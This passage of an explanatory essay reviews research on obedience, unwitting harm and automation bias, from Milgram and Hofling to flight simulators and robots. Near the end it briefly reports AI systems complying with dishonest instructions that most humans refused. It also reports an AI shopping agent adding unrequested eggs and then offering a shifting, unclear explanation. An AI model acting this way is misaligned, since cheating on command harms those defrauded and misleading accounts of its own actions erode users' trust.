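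Disbelief is a particular problem for the results on distance. It is easier to doubt that a man is suffering when he is behind a wall than when you are holding his hand to a metal plate. Some of the drop in obedience from the next-room version to the touch version may therefore have occurred because participants were more convinced the man was suffering, not because they felt more sympathy. The counts of how many people obeyed can't separate the two effects.

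This makes 65% an unreliable estimate of how many people would knowingly injure a stranger on command. It matters less for the study of hidden purposes, since a person who continues because he thinks probably nobody is getting hurt is in some ways closer to someone who causes harm unknowingly than to a willing torturer.

Milgram's defenders cite the participants' visible strain as evidence that they believed the shocks were real. Participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, 14 of the 40 laughed nervously, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter. But Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, notes that people also showed physical signs of stress in a virtual-reality version, although the set-up was obviously fake. Still, some of Milgram's participants do seem to have believed in the shocks. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship"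 Condition* quotes a man called Carl, who went to 450 volts and was furious afterwards. When the experimenter told him that nobody had received any shocks, Carl asked whether the learner had "just put an act on".

Lönnqvist complains more broadly that social psychology rewards gloomy findings about human nature. He reports that Milgram edited his teaching film to show the most dramatic obedience and play down resistance, and that interviewers pressed participants until they explained their conduct as obedience. He accepts that the experiments have merit as demonstrations that situations influence people. He also says that his explanation of why gloomy findings last so long is partly interpretation he hasn't demonstrated.

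His complaint about the film and the interviews seems fair, but a preference for bleak results doesn't explain everything that textbooks leave out. Haslam and colleagues found that none of the ten textbooks they sampled mentioned the bleakest result, from the version in which 37 of 40 people obeyed. None discussed the effect of knowing the learner either, which is one of the more encouraging results.

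Later researchers have repeated Milgram's experiment in a milder form, stopping at 150 volts. Caspar says these replications appear to confirm his results, but they still use fake shocks, so they leave open whether participants believed they were hurting someone. Participants may have obeyed at the same rate because they had the same doubts.

### Commanders, intermediaries and agents

In Milgram's version with another person at the switch, the participant was an assistant who read out words, whereas a person in the middle of a real chain of command usually passes orders on. *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles in the Milgram Obedience Paradigm* (Kilham and Mann, 1974) compared people who passed on the experimenter's orders with people who carried them out, and found that those who passed them on were more obedient. A person who passes on an order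 can tell himself that somebody else is doing the harm and could still refuse.

Their experiment used Milgram's deception too. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues avoid most of the problem by using real shocks, which are painful but mild. Participants set the strength at their own pain threshold beforehand, agree to take part in front of one another, and usually take turns as the victim.

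Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied whether responsibility shifts from the person who causes pain to the person who ordered it. They recruited women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided for herself 60 times whether to give the victim a shock, and earned five cents for each shock. In another, the commander decided and the agent had to obey, and both earned the money.

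The researchers asked participants how responsible they felt and also measured their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Each key press produced a tone after a fraction of a second, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it really is, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

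In the first experiment, with 35 women in the analysis, agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. So obeying weakened their sense of agency, as earlier studies had also found. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477) or just watched the agent choose (475), so giving orders did not strengthen their own sense of agency. By this measure, neither the commander nor the agent felt full agency over a shock that was ordered.

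What the participants said about responsibility was different. The table puts their average ratings, in per cent, beside those from a later pair of studies in which each participant was sometimes a commander and sometimes only passed orders on:

| Position | 2018, first experiment | 2018, second experiment | 2022, first study | 2022, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 89 | 83 | – | – |
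| Agent, under orders | 41 | 37 | – | – |
| Commander of a person | 81.5 | 90 | 81 | 76 |
| Commander of a robot | – | – | 82 | 86 |
| Intermediary | – | – | 56 | 56 |

Commanders said they felt responsible, even though the time estimates suggested a weak sense of agency. Caspar and colleagues think commanders may have known they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. The two measures may instead capture different things, since a person can accept blame for an act without the physical feeling of doing it.

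A weakness of the first experiment was that agents pressed a key while commanders only spoke. In the second, with 31 women in the analysis, commanders gave their orders by pressing a key, and being in charge still did not strengthen their sense of agency. However, the delay commanders had to judge included the agent's reaction time, so it was longer and more variable than the delay agents judged.

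If removal from the act makes people more willing to cause harm, commanders should have chosen more shocks than free agents. In the first experiment they did, but only slightly (31.6 out of 60 against 29.2). In the second, free agents chose more than commanders (36.3 against 31.3). The researchers suggest that this was because the victim couldn't tell whose decision a shock had been, which let agents hide behind the commander. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, whether the victim can tell who made the decision may matter more than whether that person is a step removed from the act.

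All the participants were women, with an average age of about 22. They knew that everyone would take every role, which may have spread responsibility more than a fixed hierarchy would.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added the role of intermediary. In some rounds, each participant chose which order to send to an agent, and in others they passed on the experimenter's order. They could see the victim's hand twitch at each shock on live video. The first study used brain scans and included 38 people in its analysis of behaviour. The second recorded electrical brain activity in 48 people.

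When the experimenter told intermediaries to order 30 shocks, they passed on about 25 in the first study and about 27.5 in the second. People in the second study ordered fewer, about 22.5, when they were free to decide, but this difference shows the effect of being under orders, not of being removed from the act. Intermediaries felt less responsible than commanders in both studies. Only the second study measured their sense of agency, which was no different from that of commanders.

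The brain scans showed no reliable difference between commanders and intermediaries in their response to the victim's pain. The researchers then added scans from an earlier experiment in which agents pressed the shock button themselves. A pattern of brain activity that tends to appear when people see someone else's body in pain was weaker in intermediaries than in agents who had chosen freely. But those agents both made the decision and pressed the button, so the difference could reflect either. Agents under orders are a better comparison for isolating the effect of distance, and the difference between them and intermediaries was not statistically significant.

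The brain analysis included only 23 people. The researchers excluded 12 others because they gave too few shocks to measure, so the results leave out many of those most reluctant to hurt anyone. All the participants could also see the victim's hand, whereas a real intermediary, such as a manager who forwards an instruction, often sees nothing of the result. These experiments can't show how that affects them.

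### How often people refuse

Caspar reports that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested, about 3%, disobeyed her orders. Of those 27, 21 refused to give shocks because they wanted to spare the other person, three did the opposite of whatever she said, and three gave shocks when she had told them not to. Her volunteers obeyed much more than Milgram's did, but the shocks she ordered were mild and safe, and the victims had agreed to them. In a separate part of the experiment, many of the volunteers could choose freely, and some said this had made it easier to accept orders in the rest.

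The 2022 intermediaries don't fit this pattern or Kilham and Mann's finding. Across the two studies, 25 of 88 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed on at least some trials, 20 of them to spare the victim. That is a far higher proportion than 27 in 800. The comparison is loose because the experiments differed in other ways, but it shows no sign that passing on orders made people more obedient.

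Caspar wanted to study refusal, but her earlier volunteers had almost never refused, so she designed an experiment to produce more disobedience. She gave her orders through headphones from another room and told the agents to give a shock in 64 of 96 trials. Of about 180 volunteers, 108 deliberately disobeyed at least once. Her absence may have increased disobedience, as the experimenter's absence did in Milgram's versions, but she changed too many other things at the same time for anyone to be sure.

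Volunteers refused far fewer orders to give a shock when they were given a reason for the orders. Without one, they refused 43%. Others were told that this was a control study of the brain activity involved in pressing buttons, and had electrodes on their fingers that supposedly recorded their muscles. They refused only 20%. The explanation worked much like a cover story, but it didn't hide the harm. The volunteers could still see the victim's hand twitch, and they knew from their own experience what the shocks felt like. Paying them five cents per shock had a similar effect, reducing refusals from 45% to 25%.

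Awareness of the victim also seems to matter. Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says "No!"*, scanned the brains of 57 adults as they received orders to give shocks. Those whose brains responded more strongly to the victim's pain while they were obeying tended to refuse more often. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the stronger response caused the refusals. The study also brought back some deception, because the victim was an actor and the researchers had secretly turned the shocks down until they no longer hurt.

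Outside this kind of laboratory, refusal can be the normal response. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues had people instruct either another person or an AI system to do a task that rewarded cheating. Most of the human agents refused openly dishonest instructions, while the AI systems mostly complied.

No experimenter stood over these human agents, and nobody led them towards the dishonest act in small steps. They also knew exactly what they were being asked to do. If the instruction had presented the same false figure as a routine correction, they would have had much less reason to refuse, and the experiment doesn't show how many would have complied.

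In the same study, the people giving the instructions asked for more cheating when they could set a machine a broad goal or train it on examples than when they had to spell out what it should do. Vague instructions may therefore make harm easier for the planner as well as the executor, because neither has to put the dishonest part into words.

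## Why do people follow routine instructions without asking what they are for?

The people who refused to cheat in the delegation experiment knew that the instruction was dishonest, but most instructions at work are not obviously wrong. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling reported the experiment that comes closest to that situation, which took place on hospital wards. A stranger telephoned 22 nurses, said he was a doctor and ordered an excessive dose of a drug. All but one were ready to give it.

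### The telephone order

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith rang nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient called Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills were inert, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient received one.

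The nurses had four reasons to refuse. They didn't know the caller, Dr Smith, hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was double the maximum on the box. They needed no special knowledge to see any of this, yet only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. Of the 21 who complied, about half had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they were fully unwitting executors with no conflict to resolve. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. This split is only approximate, because a nurse who has just learned that the call was a test may find it easier to admit to carelessness than to having gone ahead despite noticing the dose.

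The nurses also said that many doctors gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Telephone orders were against the rules, but breaking this rule was routine on night shifts.

Hofling's team described the same scenario in writing to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This comparison is limited because most of the 33 were students and nobody was on the telephone waiting for an answer. Still, Simply Psychology reports that Mazzocco and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 when they asked 414 adults about Milgram's experiment. The adults predicted much less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from other people. Telling half of them the real figure did not significantly change their predictions about themselves.

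### When the nurses knew the drug

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, and only two got ready to give it. This time the nurses knew the drug, Valium, and the physician whose name the caller used, and they were free to talk to colleagues.

The gap between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 is far too large to be due to chance, even with groups this small. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their study can't show which one mattered. The science-education site JoVE attributes the difference to being able to discuss the order with others, but the study's design doesn't support singling out that change.

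The familiar doctor's name probably isn't what led 16 nurses to refuse, since it should have made the order easier to believe. The remaining explanations are knowing the drug and being able to talk to colleagues, and the two may well work together. A nurse who knows that a dose of Valium is dangerous has something definite to tell a colleague, while nobody on the ward knew more about Astroten than what was on the label.

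Later simulations fall between these two results. According to Simply Psychology, Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior physician give 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and half of the teams followed it. Violato and colleagues (2022) had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedicine students watch a supposed senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 21 of them never directly challenged him. That number may be too low. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* lists as a limitation that the actors came across as dismissive rather than authoritative, and the staff running the simulation wondered whether this had made it easier to object.

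These situations differ too much to average into a single rate of obedience. But someone planning harm can often choose the situation, and would benefit from one like Hofling's, in which a person working at night is hurried, is dealing with an unfamiliar item, and has no one to ask.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

The nurses who missed the label may not have been paying attention, because the call resembled so many earlier ones. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, argued that in much social behaviour, people recognise a familiar kind of situation, assume that this time is like the last, and follow a script without taking in the details.

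Their best-known test took place at a copying machine in a New York university library. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Some also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, and others heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

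| What the experimenter said | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Request with an empty reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Request with a real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but did not help when it was large. They concluded that people follow a rule of roughly "favour plus reason, so comply" until complying takes some effort, and then begin to pay attention to the reason.

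The whole effect is a difference of five people, between 9 and 14 out of 15, though popular accounts have turned it into the claim that "because" is a magic word. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that the 33-point gap for small favours has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just statistically significant. The more interesting claim, that the empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones, rests on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19, which is not significant. With both sizes of favour combined, a real reason did better than an empty one, with 62.5% of people agreeing compared with 50%, and 37.5% agreed when given no reason.

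The result has not held up well elsewhere either. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Folkes described further studies at copying machines. Two compared new requests with Langer's own and did not reproduce her result. In another, people were less willing to step aside for someone who didn't want to wait than for someone who felt really sick, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Folkes changed the wording, so the studies were not exact repeats of Langer's. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is plausible but, as Gelman points out, much weaker than the claim that made Langer's study famous.

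A less famous experiment in the same 1978 paper comes closer to office work. Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-question survey to people in Manhattan, with a covering letter that had no letterhead and gave no good reason to reply. Among doctors, 11 of 20 sent it back when the letter followed a usual form, such as a polite request with a signature, but only 6 of 19 did when the form was slightly off, such as a signed demand. People picked at random from the telephone directory did not show this pattern, with 4 of 20 replying to the usual form and 7 of 19 to the other. The researchers suggested afterwards that these people were used to a different kind of letter, but with numbers this small, that explanation is a guess.

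Even if the photocopier result is right, it is little reason to expect people to question requests that do serious damage, because "large" meant inconvenient for the person being asked. The records clerk in the payment fraud needs perhaps a minute to change an account number, so the effort gives her no reason to stop and think, however much her employer stands to lose.

### Small steps

The shocks in Milgram's experiment started at 15 volts and rose in 15-volt steps to a maximum of 450. The psychologist Gilbert argued in 1981 that this gradual increase accounted for much of the participants' obedience, an argument Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) recount in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. The first shock is little more than a signal that the learner has made a mistake. After that, no switch marks the point where a participant ought to stop. A man who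 has just given 135 volts needs a reason why 150 is different, and if he decides that 150 is wrong, he has to wonder about 135 as well. The first refusals in Milgram's 1963 study fit this account, since they came when something new happened, the learner's pounding on the wall.

Gilbert's argument concerns people who can see that they are causing pain. Someone who doesn't know she is causing harm has no growing harm to get used to, but small steps can still teach her what is normal. Hofling's caller made only one request, but years of harmless telephone orders had already made the rule against them look more like a formality. Simply Psychology similarly notes that once people commonly break a rule, another breach no longer works as a warning. A planner who finds such a workplace can make the harmful request without starting with smaller ones.

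### Handing over responsibility

Milgram explained obedience by what he called the agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) quotes his definition, in which a man feels responsible to the authority but not for the content of what the authority tells him to do. Milgram also argued that people who accept an authority tend to accept its account of what is going on, so that "although the subject performs the action, he allows authority to define its meaning". This second idea fits hidden purposes better, because a cover story works in almost exactly this way.

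Some of the nursing evidence fits the agentic state. Dr Smith offered to sign the form himself, which seemed to make him responsible for the dose. According to JoVE, a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass found that nurses who refused an order felt more personal responsibility than those who complied. But nobody asked Hofling's nurses about responsibility. Those who had noticed the dose said instead that doctors know what is safe, and those who had missed it could not have been handing over responsibility for a problem they didn't know about.

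Researchers who asked people about responsibility got conflicting answers. After Milgram's experiment, participants divided responsibility between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had disobeyed held mainly themselves responsible, but according to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had fully obeyed assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves.

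Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, found even less sign of a transfer of responsibility. Their experimenter told people to shred live beetles in a coffee grinder, which had a false bottom that kept the beetles safe. When he only gave the instruction, 22 of 23 people complied. When he also reminded them that the decision was theirs, 7 of 22 did. In a second experiment, 22 of 31 complied without the reminder and 11 of 30 with it. The people who complied rated their own responsibility close to the top of the scale, and higher for the beetles than for the coffee beans they had ground earlier.

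Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state by pointing out that such ratings come too late. People who have finished the task have had time to blame themselves and may have felt quite differently in front of the machine. The same objection applies to the beetle experiment. Caspar's volunteers, however, said afterwards that they felt much less responsible under orders than when they chose freely, possibly because they did both and could compare, while each of Götz's participants experienced only one condition. Orders probably lessen people's feeling of responsibility, but they don't remove it in the way a strict reading of Milgram would require.

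### Sharing the goal

The main rival theory is engaged followership, developed by Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher. It holds that people keep following the instructions because they identify with the experimenter's scientific work and want it to succeed. Their paper *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* revisits the usual lesson of Milgram's experiments, that normal men would kill a stranger simply because an authority ordered it.

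There is some evidence for this. When Caspar asked obedient volunteers for their reasons, they mentioned science 31 times out of 70, for instance saying they hadn't wanted to bias the study. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies on whether people follow harmful instructions more readily when the research seems typical of science. Götz and colleagues cite a study of this kind in which this impression mostly did increase obedience.

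Grzyb and Dolinski call the support for the theory very weak. They argue that Milgram's participants were under too much strain, and needed too much urging, to be willing helpers. They also point out that in the followership researchers' own data, experts who rated Milgram's most widely cited version expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet most participants went to the end. In another 2025 study by Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues, people obeyed just as much when the experimenter presented the work as a commercial marketing test.

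Birney and other followership researchers had already answered the point about strain in 2022. They wrote that participants remain aware of the learner's plight, and sensitive to it, even as they go on giving shocks. Under both theories, then, people should feel torn, so evidence of stress can't decide between them. The expert ratings don't settle it either, because the followership theory mainly predicts which versions of the experiment will produce more obedience, and in the same data obedience did rise with identification with the experimenter. The marketing result is a more serious problem for the theory. Defenders could say that people identify with any study they have agreed to help, but that would make the theory much harder to test.

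Followership plausibly explains why Hofling's nurses obeyed, since a nurse and a doctor share the goal of treating the patient. Rank and Jacobson's nurses presumably cared about their patients just as much, and refused because they could see that the order would harm one. A shared goal seems to help a planner only while the executor can't tell that the instruction works against that goal. The theory explains little about the photocopier study, where two strangers had no common project.

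Grzyb and Dolinski also ran an experiment with 80 people in Poland, using a version of Milgram's procedure that stopped at 150 volts. Half of the participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables. The other half only tested him, as Milgram's participants had. Grzyb and Dolinski reasoned that people who had taught the learner would feel partly responsible for his mistakes, and so would be less likely to slip into the agentic state.

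Of the participants who only tested the learner, 36 of 40 (90%) went to 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 (77.5%) of those who had taught him. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .130), and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.73 to 9.32, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The experimenter had to urge those who had taught the learner more often (p = .025). Grzyb and Dolinski take this as a sign that refusals would have come later, since most of the people who broke off in Milgram's experiments had already needed urging.

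That is reasonable as a suggestion. But Grzyb and Dolinski also say that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" people's behaviour, although their own Bayesian analysis of who went to the end favoured no difference by about seven to one. The experiment also can't settle the dispute between the theories, because it didn't measure how responsible people felt and, as they concede, followership could predict either result. Teaching might draw someone closer to the learner or to the study.

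### Avoiding a scene

Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they refused to continue in front of the experimenter. Russell and Künstler make this dread central to their explanation, which Grzyb and Dolinski find promising. Künstler sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.61% of participants continued to the end in the versions that did, and 11.25% in those that didn't. Künstler knew the results before sorting the versions, which also differ in other ways, but Haslam and colleagues also found less obedience when the experimenter was far away.

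In *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians went through a simulation in which their supervisor made a mistake that endangered a mother and her baby. Some only reported the clinical facts, while others arranged the facts to sway the supervisor. Both approaches let a junior doctor object without telling a senior doctor that he was wrong. Delaloye's resuscitation teams followed the wrong order more often when the actor who gave it had a more hierarchical manner.

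Fear of causing a scene can't explain why some nurses complied without noticing the dose, because they had nothing to object to. This fear also seems to depend on who is asking. At the photocopier, 19 of 25 people refused a stranger's large, unexplained request in person. Refusing a doctor is harder for a nurse, who has to keep working with doctors. Asking what an order is for is milder than refusing it, but a touchy superior may hear the question as an accusation. In the strip-search calls, asking would have meant doubting a police officer.

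### Trusting people who usually know better

People may obey because they trust the experimenter, a kinder reading of obedience that Blass traces to the psychologist Mixon. Blass distinguishes a person who is in authority, and so has the right to give orders, from one who is an authority, and so knows the subject. He showed college students an edited film of one of Milgram's participants, stopped it after the 180-volt shock, and asked them to rank six reasons why the man had kept going. The experimenter's expertise came first, with his right to give orders very close behind. Fear of the consequences came third, though the differences among the leading reasons were not significant. Admiration for the experimenter came last. The students were guessing about a stranger some thirty years later, so their rankings show only what seems plausible to an onlooker.

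One of Milgram's participants stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks did no permanent tissue damage, he replied that he was an electrical engineer, had received shocks himself and knew what they did. Like the nurses who knew Valium, he could judge the matter for himself, so the experimenter's expertise counted for less. If this explanation is right, people should comply most when they know least about what they are handling, and both nursing studies fit that prediction.

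Trust does not explain why so many of Milgram's participants trembled and stuttered, since a man who fully believed the experimenter would have had no reason to. Different explanations seem to suit people who have noticed a problem and people who haven't. Trust and habit account for the clerk and for the nurses who overlooked the label. Only someone who already has doubts needs to hand over responsibility, remind herself that the work is worthwhile, or worry about offending a superior, so training staff to stand up to their bosses would not help the clerk, who had noticed nothing wrong.

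### What a check is worth

Whether the clerk's trust is reasonable depends partly on how the cost of checking instructions compares with the losses it prevents. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 1 instruction in 10,000 hides a loss of $50,000, and that a check always catches it but takes $10 worth of somebody's time. Each check then saves an average of $5 ($50,000 ÷ 10,000), which is half of what it costs. Checking saves money overall only if more than 1 instruction in 5,000 is harmful.

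If 1 in 100 instructions with a warning sign, such as an unusual tone or an odd hour, were harmful, checking one would save $500 on average for the same $10. Someone who checks these instructions and lets ordinary ones through is behaving sensibly.

To raise the odds that much, the sign must be about 100 times as common in harmful instructions as in honest ones. For example, if 100 of a million instructions are harmful, the sign might appear in 50 of those and in 5,000 of the honest ones. The last row of the table shows what happens if planners learn to avoid the sign, so that only 5 harmful instructions still contain it.

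| Rule | Checks made | Cost of checking | Losses that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | $0 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| Check only where there is a warning sign | 5,050 | $50,500 | $2,500,000 | $2,550,500 |
| The same rule, once planners avoid the sign | 5,005 | $50,050 | $4,750,000 | $4,800,050 |

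Watching for warning signs halves the total cost at first, but nearly all of that benefit disappears once planners adapt. Even then, only about 1 in 10,500 of the instructions without a sign is harmful, so checking one of them is still worth less than $5. Each executor can therefore sensibly skip the check while $4.75 million is lost. Honest mistakes don't become harder to spot in this way, because nobody is trying to make them look normal. Hofling's caller left four warning signs in place, but the impostor in the payment fraud left none for the manager, who saw a correct invoice.

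The calculation doesn't justify trusting every instruction. If the possible loss is $500,000 instead of $50,000, checking an ordinary instruction is worth $50, and a check that takes only $2 of somebody's time is worth making even at the original figures. The calculation also treats the firm as one person. In practice the clerk spends the time and puts up with the irritated boss, while her employer bears the loss, so asking may not seem worthwhile to her even when the firm would want her to do it.

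She also cannot tell the odds from experience. If 1 instruction in 10,000 is harmful, she has a 90% chance of handling 1,000 of them without meeting a harmful one. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, which would make each check worth $50, she still has a 37% chance of meeting none. When the money goes missing from someone else's books, she won't see the loss, so her record will look clean to her whatever the odds are.

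## Do people defer to machines in the same way?

The payments officer in the invoice fraud released the money because the account number on his screen matched the invoice. He had no boss to please and no stranger on the telephone, but he trusted the screen much as Hofling's nurses trusted a doctor.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong prompt even though other available information contradicts it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Omission errors have no close parallel in the obedience experiments, where someone always gave an order. A person planning harm may only need an operator to do nothing, and a screen that shows nothing unusual can bring that about.

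### Pilots and students in flight simulators

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the founding experiments in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the flight problems that the system did not report. When a false message warned of an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it running normally. Many of them later remembered further signs of fire that had not been there, so they would have given an investigator a sincere but false account.

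All of these pilots had the automation, so the study couldn't show how much they would have missed without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

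Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nine of the 39 in the analysis followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

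Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Aviation Today covered it at the time in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), and wrote that the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses; the middle row is the last row minus the first.

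| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly (11.2 ÷ 88) and lost about 0.52 for each one it got wrong (6.2 ÷ 12). If those rates stayed the same, the aid would do more good than harm until it failed on about one event in five. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often. It also assumes that every event matters equally. Accidental faults affect important and unimportant events alike, but someone who controls the aid can wait for an important event before giving a false prompt.

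Adding a second person may not help much either. Skitka's team repeated the experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and the pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong prompts as the individuals. The second person also had a page of multiplication problems to do, so the result applies to busy colleagues, who probably provide most second signatures in an office, rather than to people whose only job is to check.

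### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain these errors mainly by attention. An operator must divide her limited attention between the tasks she does by hand and the task the machine does for her. Checking a reliable machine almost always confirms that it was right, so she learns that her attention is more useful elsewhere and checks less. Usually nothing bad happens as a result, which leads her to check even less.

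Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when their manual tasks compete with it for attention. Skitka's students had to work a joystick the whole time, and a payments officer on a Friday afternoon has other invoices to process. A planner who wants an error to go through therefore benefits when the machine has worked well and its operator has too much to do.

A harmless case from November 2026 shows how little attention people may give to the last step of a task when a machine has done the rest. Matt Smith, a technology investor, had an AI agent fill his online shopping cart from a photograph of his list, then checked out himself. Four cartons of 18 eggs arrived, although eggs were not on the list. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent first suggested it had misread a line in the photograph,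 then gave no reason. The story rests on Smith's own post. If it is accurate, nobody meant any harm, but Smith still paid for 72 eggs that were presumably listed on the checkout page. Reading the whole cart would have defeated much of the purpose of using an agent.

### Odd requests from robots

In the flight simulators, people followed routine prompts from a machine that was usually right. Other researchers have tested whether people will also follow strange instructions from a machine they have just seen fail.

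Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a conference room. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some participants, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While participants sat in the conference room with the door shut, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

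All 26 participants followed the robot, though it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. With a sample this small, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 13% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Another 16 participants faced robots that performed worse. Some saw the robot stop moving and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down. In another version, the robot directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. This obvious error made people question the directions, but some still followed them.

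The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot. A machine with that label in a smoky building might well have information about the fire that a visitor lacks, and people who had got lost with it once had no particular reason to think it was wrong about exits. Most of the volunteers were also college students who knew they were taking part in a study.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues used requests that are harder to defend in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015). They invited 40 people, one at a time, to have lunch at a supposed friend's house, where the friend was out and a robot received them (details in Salem and colleagues, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, 2015). The robot worked properly for half of the visitors, but for the others it drove the wrong way and carried out the wrong selection. It then asked each visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour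 orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password that the robot supplied.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone, as they can when letters are thrown in a bin but not when orange juice is poured into soil. The visitors evidently gave some thought to the consequences, even if they thought less about why a robot would make these requests.

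When asked to explain themselves, 26 of the 40 participants gave answers that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot mode", such as that they had thought a request odd but followed instructions. Eight referred to being in an experiment or said they would normally have acted differently, and six expressed regret. Some participants brought up Milgram's experiment themselves, and some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher, which would mean they were partly obeying a person.

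Milgram-type experiments with robots have had mixed results. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier and colleagues (2013) had either a man or a small humanoid robot tell people to keep renaming computer files for up to 80 minutes. The task was boring but harmless, and 86% continued to the end under the man, compared with 46% under the robot. In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski (2023) put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's place in a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, and 90% of participants followed every instruction. The same share went to 150 volts under a human experimenter when Grzyb and Dolinski had participants only test the learner. Both robot studies were small, and in both the robot acted on behalf of a university.

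### Random advice on whether to kill

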